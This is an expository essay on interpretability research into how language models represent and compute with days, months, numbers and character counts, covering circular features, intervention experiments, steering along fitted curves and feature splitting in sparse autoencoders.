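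Checking how well a formula fits a network's outputs is a weaker test. With one circle left in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula also explained 75%, so someone who tried only the clock formula could have concluded that it was roughly right. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, in artificial data, the waves used in the clock method explained 81% of the variance in scores generated by the pizza formula, and the waves used in the pizza method explained the same share for scores generated by the clock formula.

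### Searching for circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for circles in language models without deciding in advance which concepts to examine. They first had to define when a feature requires more than one dimension, since any two features can be plotted in two dimensions.

They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or never active together, as with separate detectors for different breeds of dog. Other features are irreducible, such as the days of the week on a circle. If the horizontal coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal one is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. The coordinates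 depend on each other in this way however we rotate the circle.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured the degree to which each of the two conditions holds. The separability index is the minimum information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band. A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have a low mixture index because a narrow band can cover only two of them.

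The candidates came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE could reconstruct a circle from two latents, but most points would need both to be active, which training penalises. So it tends to learn many latents spread round the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

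For GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half the groups by eye. Three groups formed ordered circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. On a combined score from the two indices, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found circles for days and months, but no other clear examples. In most of these plots, the circle lay in the second and third principal components. The first reflected how strongly the group was active, so the direction with the most variance didn't distinguish one day from another.

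### Replacing one month with another

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models calculate with the circles of days and months, using weekday prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and month prompts like "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations gave 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Neither model could do the same sums when they were written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

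The intervention changed the activation at the day or month word in the prompt:

1. Reduce the activations at that word to their five main principal components, and fit a probe that maps each day or month to its place on a circle.
2. Choose a different day or month, and set the circular part of the activation to the place of the new one.
3. Replace everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original word remains there.

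Changing the circle made the model answer as if the prompt had named the new month, as expected if later layers can get the month from the circle. In the early layers of both models, this change had almost the same effect as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the new word. It usually worked better than copying in only the five principal components.

The circles found with the SAE also worked. Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative number means that the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average difference was −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the prompts and −2.01 with the SAE circle. The SAE circle was more robust, however. When applied two layers earlier, it still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted circle gave 0.03 and no longer worked.

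In a further test on Mistral 7B, the researchers moved the activation to many points inside and outside the circle, including points where no weekday lies. The model's answer depended on the angle of the point, which is good evidence that later layers use the angle to identify the day.

The experiment doesn't test the addition. It made all its changes at the word for the day or month, before the model had combined it with the duration. In layers 15 to 17, the model copies the information to the last token of the prompt, where it will produce the answer, and changes at the original word have little effect after that. Seven points in any other arrangement might also have carried the name of the day, as long as later layers could tell them apart.

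Engels and colleagues had only indirect evidence about the calculation, because they inferred it from the shape of the activations. At the last token of Mistral 7B's weekday prompts, they subtracted everything in the layer-25 activations that the starting day and the duration could explain separately. The remainder formed a clear circle of answer days. They took this as a sign that the model "may be" using a clock or pizza method in its late layers, which was a reasonable suggestion given the small networks.

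### Six plus eight makes fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different method. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then wraps around the year by converting 14 into February.

The tests covered months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. For durations of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. When the month's number and the duration added up to 12 or less, as in "three months after June" (6 + 3), the model was right every time. When they added up to more than 12, it was right only 55% of the time over durations of up to two years. On a circle, four months after November is the same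 rotation as four months after January, so there is no obvious reason why a model that calculated by rotation would do worse on one than the other.

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions, which test whether part of an activation holds a particular variable. For example, the two prompts could be "six months after October" and "two months after April". If part of the activation holds only the starting month, copying that part from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer December, two months after October. Copying the entire activation couldn't test this, because it would also carry over the six.

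The relevant part is a subspace, a small set of directions at right angles to one another. If R is a matrix with those directions as its columns, h the activation of the prompt that receives the copy and h′ the activation of the other prompt, the new activation is

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

This replaces the component of h within the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. An optimisation procedure searched the activation's 4,096 dimensions for subspaces of up to 16 dimensions that made the copies work. Since a search can find directions that work only by luck, the researchers tested the result on 512 pairs of prompts that the search had not used.

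The results changed sharply at the layer 18 MLP on the last token. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's activation separately, while attention moves information between tokens.) The starting month and the duration occupied separate subspaces just before this MLP. Just after it, the experimenters could no longer swap them cleanly, but they could swap the answer.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Duration, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
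|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary sums | 62% | 64% | 97% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the predicted answer. In ordinary sums, where the starting point and the duration are the two numbers being added, the variables were harder to separate, but the answer still appeared at the same place.

Two tasks can use the same location in a model without using the same calculation, so Feucht and colleagues copied answers between tasks. They took the answer subspace from the sum "6+8=" and inserted it into month prompts, and the model then tended to answer February. At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answered such month questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time.

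In the other direction, copying the answer subspace from "six months after August" into a sum prompt made the model answer 14, the sum of 8 and 6. Across the month prompts, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The intervention never made the model more likely to answer with a month. Prompts with the same answer but different sums also produced different numbers, so March became 3 from one prompt and 15 from another. Since 3 and 15 are the same point on a circle of twelve months, the activation at layer 18 contained information that such a circle can't represent.

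The same test explains many of the errors. For example, the model gave the wrong month for "Twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from month questions that the model had got wrong into the sum prompt, which then produced the correct total in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

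### Circles with the wrong period

Llama-3.1-8B adds using circles of ordinary numbers rather than circles of days or months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums to find pairs of directions along which the total traces a sine and a cosine. They found clear signals for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and more diffuse ones for larger periods such as 50 and 100. These periods suit a decimal number system and do not include 7, 12 or 24. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had earlier reported that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent single numbers with a separate circle for each decimal digit. Shifting a digit by 5 on its circle often changed the number accordingly.

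A total of 14 has a place on each of these circles. The table compares these circles with a circle of twelve months for totals from 2 to 36, the range in the month questions.

| Period | Angle of 14 | Other totals at the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | Every even number |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 252° | 34 |
| 12 (months) | 60° | 2, 26 |

The total 14 falls at the same point as 2 on the circle of months, which gives February, but at the same point as 4 on a circle with period 10, which would give April. The periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore not enough to pick out the right month. The model also needs a longer period to tell 14 from 4 and a later step to turn 14 into February. The short periods still help to distinguish neighbouring totals, which lie close together on a large circle. For example, 14 and 15 are 3.6° apart with a period of 100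 but on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 2.

To check that these circles affect the answer, the researchers used the probes from ordinary sums to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so moving the activation to the position of 6 on every circle should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, this steering worked well on every task. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and steering largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the same researchers, many of whom work there, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Something else in the activation presumably also affects the answer.

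The results are least clear for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied totals between tasks, Monday behaved like 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. The model may not number the days consistently, and the researchers don't claim to understand how it numbers them.

### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. For each neuron in the layer-18 MLP, they projected its output vector onto the answer subspace for ordinary sums and measured what fraction of the vector's length remained. The fraction was above 0.4 for 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP. All the neurons that met the same threshold for months and weekdays were among these 28, and so were all but one of those for hours. They then set the outputs of the 28 neurons to zero and, separately, those of all the other neurons in the MLP.

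| Task | Unmodified accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of what this MLP contributes to calendar questions therefore comes from the neurons it uses for ordinary sums. The model still scored well above chance without them, so it has other ways to answer.

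The neurons form groups, one for each period. The responses of the period 5 neurons, for example, repeat whenever the total rises by 5, and these neurons write to the circle with period 5. Each neuron pushes the activation in its own direction, and the pushes add up to a vector that points to the total's place on the circle. The period 2 group has two neurons, which separate odd totals from even ones. Without them, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers, as we would expect if the large circles alone were imprecise.

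Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, when the question is about hours, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the duration. The clock method also requires multiplying two inputs, so the model may be doing something like clock arithmetic on its decimal circles.

This bears on an older dispute about whether language models follow a definite algorithm when they do arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a rival view, in which they follow none and instead use neurons that each apply a rule of thumb. A neuron that responds to odd totals looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but neurons that share a period carry out a single addition together. The two views may therefore partly describe the same thing at different scales.

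### How far the two studies conflict

Engels and colleagues describe the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, while Feucht and colleagues conclude that the addition doesn't depend on them. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different parts of the process. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle of months at the month word, in every layer they examined. But they could not find a circle of answer months at the last token when the model forms the total. It appeared there reliably only from layers 22 to 25, although they could already swap the answer after layer 18.

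Both sets of results fit one sequence. The month circle represents the month at the point where the prompt names it. Attention moves this information to the last token, the MLP in layer 18 does the addition on decimal circles, and later layers convert the total back into a month, which also lies on a circle. The circle of answer days that Engels and colleagues saw at layer 25 would then be a result of the calculation rather than its mechanism. A person might likewise use a wall calendar only to find August and point to February, doing the sum in their head.

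The failure to find a month circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the search covered only the five principal components with the most variance. Engels and colleagues found their answer circle only after removing other signals that hid it. The copying experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the model distinguishes 3 from 15 at this point. A month circle, even a hidden one, could not provide that distinction, since both numbers would have the same position on it.

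The studies do conflict over the suggestion that the model computes the answer by a clock or pizza method on the calendar circle. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence is clearly against it. Neither team ran the decisive test on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the models that Engels and colleagues used, and Feucht and colleagues warn that the mechanism they found may not carry over to other models. Both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have decimal circles, so they could use that mechanism, but the circles alone don't show that they use it for months.

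The models' errors might help show whether they calculate with a circle of months. Both studies used the same 144 combinations of a month and a duration of up to twelve months. In 66 of them, the month's number and the duration add up to 12 or less, and in the other 78 the answer falls in the next year. Split this way, the published results give the following numbers of correct answers.

| Model | Same year (66 questions) | Next year (78 questions) |
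|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 65 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B had serious trouble with questions that crossed the end of the year. This could mean that the other two models rotate, or equally that they add in the ordinary way and convert the total more reliably. The studies also worded their questions differently, which can change accuracy a lot. When Feucht and colleagues reworded the same months question to be about a birthday, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81% to 51%, and with a pregnancy it fell to 19%. Error patterns can therefore suggest which method a model uses, but they can't replace an intervention at the step in question.

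### What a visible circle shows about use

GPT-2 has some of the clearest circles of days and months in the study by Engels and colleagues, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. A model can therefore have clear circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 may use its circles for something else, such as predicting the next word in a list of dates.

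Even in a network trained only on modular addition, some circles hardly affect the answers. The pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had six circles. It reached 99.7% accuracy with three of them and only 16.7% with the other three. The researchers suspect that the second three formed early in training to handle the opposite pairs that the first three got wrong. Later, as weight decay trimmed the network, the second three lost most of their influence on the output but stayed in the number vectors, so a plot would still show all six. Only an ablation would show that three of them were nearly redundant.

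Conversely, Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums with circles whose periods nobody would look for in a plot of the months. Feucht and colleagues found these decimal circles by studying a different task. If they had ranked the model's circles by how clearly the months lined up, they would have put the calendar circle first and might have missed the decimal ones.

Word statistics alone can produce a ring of months, so finding one is little evidence that a model calculates with it. A circle that the statistics can't explain is better evidence that the task required it at some stage of training. Showing that the network uses the circle now, and for what, still requires an intervention. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, later layers use the circle at the word "August" to identify which month the question is about. At the last token, Llama-3.1-8B does the addition with other circles. A model can therefore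 depend on a circle at one step of a question and not at the next.

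## What lies between the points of a curved representation

A language model has only seven points to arrange in a circle when it represents the days of the week, but researchers usually draw the whole circle. An experimenter can then move an activation to the position halfway between Monday and Tuesday, though it is unclear whether that position means anything. This affects what we can infer about importance, because someone who trusts the whole curve can treat it as a scale and take a wide gap or a fine gradation as evidence of which differences matter to the model.

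### Drawing a curve through a few averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure for weekdays has four steps.

1. Ask the model many questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activation at the end of each prompt.
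2. Use PCA to reduce each activation to 64 numbers.
3. Average the activations that share an answer, which gives one point for each day.
4. Join the seven points with a cubic spline, a chain of simple curves that meet without corners, and close it into a loop.

The data fix this loop at only seven places. The spline formula fills in the rest, and the loop would be just as smooth if the model never produced an activation between two days. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call the belief that every point on a fitted curve stands for a meaningful value of the concept the "continuous manifold assumption". They ask for evidence that ordinary inputs produce activations in the gaps and that those activations affect the output as in-between values would. For weekdays, an in-between value could be a time of day, since 11 pm on Monday is nearly Tuesday, or doubt about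 which of two days is meant.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

In the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. They also gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the plane defined by the day names alone. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. These activations fall between the weekday points, as the assumption requires, but Engels and colleagues did not test whether later layers use the shifts.

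At layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any day. The shape of a circle explains this, because if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

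The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's outputs, using the probabilities of the possible answers as coordinates. They checked whether values that are far apart in the activations are also far apart in the outputs. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of distances.

| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
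| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the outputs and searched for activations that would make the model's output change smoothly from one answer to another. The paths they found followed the fitted activation curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, R² was 0.77 for the paths and 0.42 for the straight line, where 1 is a perfect match. For ages the match was weaker, at 0.47 for the paths and 0.24 for the straight line.

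This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide for steering than a straight line, but weaker evidence about what lies between the averages. The correlations compare distances between those averages, which are the points the researchers measured. The smooth steering took place four layers from the end of the model, where an activation translates almost directly into scores for the possible answers. Suppose the remaining layers only computed those scores, and that moving from Monday's average to Tuesday's steadily raised Tuesday's score minus Monday's from −4 to 4. Considering only these two answers, the probability of Tuesday would be 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 88% at three quarters. The output would change smoothly even if no ordinary prompt ever produced an activation between the two averages.

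### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues therefore intervened much earlier, at layer 2, and at the weekday itself. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. They avoided calendar arithmetic at first because it makes the model likely to name a day. The model gave weekdays 74% of the next-token probability on the arithmetic prompts, but only 2% at the end of these sentences.

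They fitted a ring in the same way, but in the full activation space. Let s(u) be the point on the ring at position u, which runs from 0 to 1 over the week, and let c be the average for the day in the prompt. To steer a prompt with activation a, they replaced a with a + s(u) − c. As they moved round the ring in equal steps, the output of Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The output changed much more smoothly when they steered at layer 28.

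A second measurement used the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of a late activation changes when each coordinate of an early one changes slightly. Its overall size measures how sensitive the model is at that point, regardless of direction. Gupta and colleagues computed it over a grid that covered the ring, its interior and a band outside it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, with more sensitive regions between them.

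In GPT-2 XL, the pattern was clear only for changes along the ring. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
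| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Gupta and colleagues read low sensitivity as a sign of normal activations, because earlier studies found that small changes to a model's usual activations tend to have little effect on its output. They add that nobody yet knows what causes these regions of low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity identifies normal activations reliably. The names of the days are also separate words, and this alone might make the output change in seven steps. When the researchers excluded weekday words from the output, the effect shrank substantially, but seven peaks remained.

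The staircase also appeared with the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, as long as the change was made at the weekday in layer 2. The two results are therefore compatible, because the layers in between sharpen a gradual change into steps. For these prompts, the staircase shows that the later layers map most positions on the ring to one day or another. It doesn't prove that the early representation is discrete, because the later layers could be rounding a continuous position to the nearest day.

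### Hours, doubts and ordinary sentences

Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that might put Llama-3.1-8B's activations in the gaps between points. They began with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours and all seven days. Early hours shifted a day towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. If the ring were a weekly clock, each day would span about 51°, and its earliest and latest hours should have been more than 20° either side of its average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size as the hours did.

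They then steered prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring worked as a weekly clock, moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day would add 12 hours. Moves of up to half a day in either direction changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same length off the ring, along the direction that separates early times from late ones, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the activation moved. The model has a direction for the time of day that affects its answers, but it lies almost entirely outside the weekday ring.

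Uncertainty between two days might also fill the gaps, although a point halfway between Monday and Wednesday could be confused with Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference became more even, the activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day firmly, but their angle from the nearest spoke was no larger. A plot of only the overall average would have hidden this, because the average of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster falls between them even if no single activation does. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, the spokes were too close together to separate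 the clusters cleanly, so the test provides the least evidence about these gaps, which are the most important ones for the continuous view.

The broadest search used 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers removed the effect of the preceding text. Before that, the gaps between days looked full, because activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. To remove the effect, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23, because the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

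These results are strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B represents the weekdays as seven states in a circular order. Gupta and colleagues still treat the circle as meaningful, since it reflects real similarities between the days. They point out that their sensitivity results could depend on how they drew the curve between the averages, and that separate states are likely for weekdays because there are only seven. They leave quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, to later work.

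### A curve for counting characters

Some evidence about colour comes from models that process images. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) used synthetic images that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, and found that the activations for the intermediate images lay between those for the two ends. Orange is a real colour between yellow and red, so we would expect some inputs to produce activations there. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the intermediate positions.

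Predicting line breaks involves a curve with evidence of both occupation and use. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150.

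The average activations for each count form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions, even though a linear probe predicted the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985. On a straight line, either the high counts would have very long vectors or neighbouring counts would be very close together. A curve that bends through several dimensions can separate the counts while keeping the vectors at similar lengths.

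Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, researchers removed the curve's subspace at an early layer, which greatly raised the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. The second used a text with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit, so the model would normally predict a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this only in the curve's six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the prediction.

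Later layers also use positions all along the curve. Some attention heads rotate the count curve against a similar curve for the line width, so the two match when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters are left on the line. The mechanism works for any width, so each count needs a usable position.

Character counts are discrete, like weekdays, but they are spaced much more closely relative to the noise. Probes on Haiku's activations typically missed the count by about 5 characters, so neighbouring counts, which differ by only one, blend into one another. For weekdays in web text, the step between neighbours was about four times the scatter that remained after Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of context. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest why a continuous curve describes character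 counts well and weekdays badly.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed such a curve through the training of a small model that learned to break lines at a fixed width. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

A clear curve is still a poor guide to how well a model performs the task. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis with open models. GPT-2 had both a weak curve and poor line breaking, but in the other models a clearer curve didn't consistently go with better line breaking. A linear probe recovered the position better from Pythia-160m than from Gemma-3-4B (R² of 0.74 against 0.49), yet Pythia-160m predicted only 36% of line breaks correctly, while every Gemma-3 model tested got at least 64%.

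### Wide gaps and fine resolution

If a model's curves reflected importance, they should separate values more widely, or more finely, where the differences matter most. The count curve is a good test because we know roughly what the task requires. Each of Haiku's sparse features for the count responds to a range of values, and the ranges widen as the count rises. The resolution is therefore finest near the start of the line, where a line break is least likely, even though an error of a few characters matters most near the end.

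A simpler explanation is that errors accumulate. The model estimates the count by adding up token lengths, and if each token contributes an independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it would be three times as large after 36 tokens as after 4. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the start of the line gives the count a natural anchor. Either way, the resolution would reflect how precisely the model can estimate the count at each point. For the decision itself, the model has a separate representation of the characters remaining, in which values near the end of the line are far apart.

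Haiku also uses the count unevenly along a line. It represents the count at almost every token, but removing the count does serious harm only before a line break. If lines are 80 characters long and tokens average about 4.5 characters, a line break comes at roughly one token in 19.

Wide gaps can also have causes unrelated to importance. *CLT Features Sharpen the Cyclical Day of Week Manifold*, a forum post, measured the spacing of the weekdays around a fitted ring and found the weekend set apart from the middle of the week. (CLT stands for cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.) The post suggests this reflects how people think about weekends. But the days were more evenly spaced in the model's outputs than in its activations.

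Frequency can also distort spacing. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model the sequence of words from a random walk across it. The model's activations formed a slightly warped copy of the grid. The researchers attribute the warping to the walk visiting inner squares more often than outer ones. In the long run, such a walk visits an inner square twice as often as a corner because an inner square has four neighbours and a corner has two, but nothing about the task makes the inner squares more valuable.

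Making an arrangement sharper also does not necessarily improve the model's answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring the decimal circles it uses for calendar sums closer to perfect circles, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy on month questions, including ones with durations of several years, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But copying only the sharpened circles into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Most of the improvement evidently came from something else that the training changed.

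### The first component depends on the prompts

Some of the same experiments show that ranking concepts by variance can mislead. In Gupta and colleagues' time-of-day prompts, the first principal component of the weekday's activation mostly tracked the hour and explained 19.5% of the variance. The weekday ring lay in the second and third components, which explained 13.5% and 11.5%. Someone who ranked concepts by component would conclude that the hour matters more than the day, even at the word that names the day.

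Engels and colleagues found the opposite with calendar arithmetic. At many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the circle of days or months lay in the first two components. Their prompts never mentioned a time of day, so variation in clock time could not take up those components. The two studies used different models, but the choice of prompts alone can change the order, because a concept held constant across prompts has no variance.

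The share of variance a feature explains depends on how often the feature occurs. A feature that adds a fixed amount A to the activation with probability p has variance A²p(1 − p). In the earlier example of French texts and Mondays, half the texts were French, and French explained 80% of the variance. If only 1% of the texts were French, the variance of French would fall from 25 to 0.99, while Monday's would stay at 6.25. French would then explain 14% of the variance, even though the network, its feature directions and its response to any given text would be the same.

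Ranking components one at a time also understates the importance of a concept that spans more than one. The two weekday components together explain 25% of the variance in Gupta and colleagues' prompts, more than the 19.5% explained by the hour. The hour ranks first only because most of its variance lies along one direction, while the weekdays form a ring, whose variance is split between two.

The shape of a curve can depend on the test text. T-Tech measured how quickly the count curve turns in its first two components, and in three of the stronger models it completed a full turn in about 155 positions. T-Tech had wrapped all the text at 150 characters, so the period may reflect the range of the test rather than a cycle the models use. In *Shape Happens*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) likewise found that dates form different shapes depending on the task and the prompt, such as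 when a question is about the season instead of the month. These shapes were still connected to the models' answers. In one example, adding noise to the shape's subspace lowered accuracy from 81% to 45%, while the same noise in a random subspace changed it by about half a percentage point.

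## What the splitting of a concept into many features shows

The curves and components in the last section depended on which prompts an experimenter chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from ordinary text, so nobody has to pick a concept and write prompts about it. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, some concepts split into many more latents than others. The number of latents doesn't necessarily show how important a concept is to the model, because the SAE has its own training loss, which may explain the splitting by itself.

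### Why a larger dictionary splits concepts

An SAE reconstructs an activation x as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and fᵢ is how strongly that latent is active, which is never negative. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to minimise the average over many activations of

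‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent and is weighted by λ, a coefficient the researchers choose. Neither term measures what the model later does with x.

Suppose a model represents a concept with a vector of length 1, and adds a vector of length 0.5 for whichever of three equally common variants is present. All four vectors are at right angles to one another. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring the slight shrinkage the penalty causes, the loss on each text that contains the concept is as follows.

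| Latents for the concept | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, pointing to the average of the variants | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.271 |
| Three, one for each variant | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Four, one general and three for what is distinctive about each variant | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

An SAE with only one latent for this concept reconstructs it with some error, and two more latents remove that error. A fourth latent would let the SAE match the model's own arrangement, but then every text would need two active latents, and the penalty would rise. Training therefore favours three narrow latents even though the model has a general direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes more generally that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a split is not evidence that the network lacks the broader concept. In a wide enough dictionary,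 splitting continues until every direction in which the data lie has its own latent. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength, and *C²R* (2026) proves that both kinds of constraint favour splitting when the reconstructions are equally good.

We can use the same numbers to work out when the SAE will split a concept instead of finding a new one. Each of the two extra latents lowers the loss by about 0.08 per text that contains the concept. For a similar concept that has no latent yet, a first latent lowers the loss on each of its texts by 0.98, from 1.25 to 0.271. The SAE should therefore split the concept it already has before it finds the new one if the existing concept is more than about 12 times as common.

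### Letters, digits and hidden text

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model and coined the term "feature splitting". One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64. An SAE with 4,096 had three, which together covered roughly the same strings, and one with 16,384 had many more.

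Of the three latents, one responded mainly to letters and one mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode into readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. This latent puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that stands for six spaces in a row.

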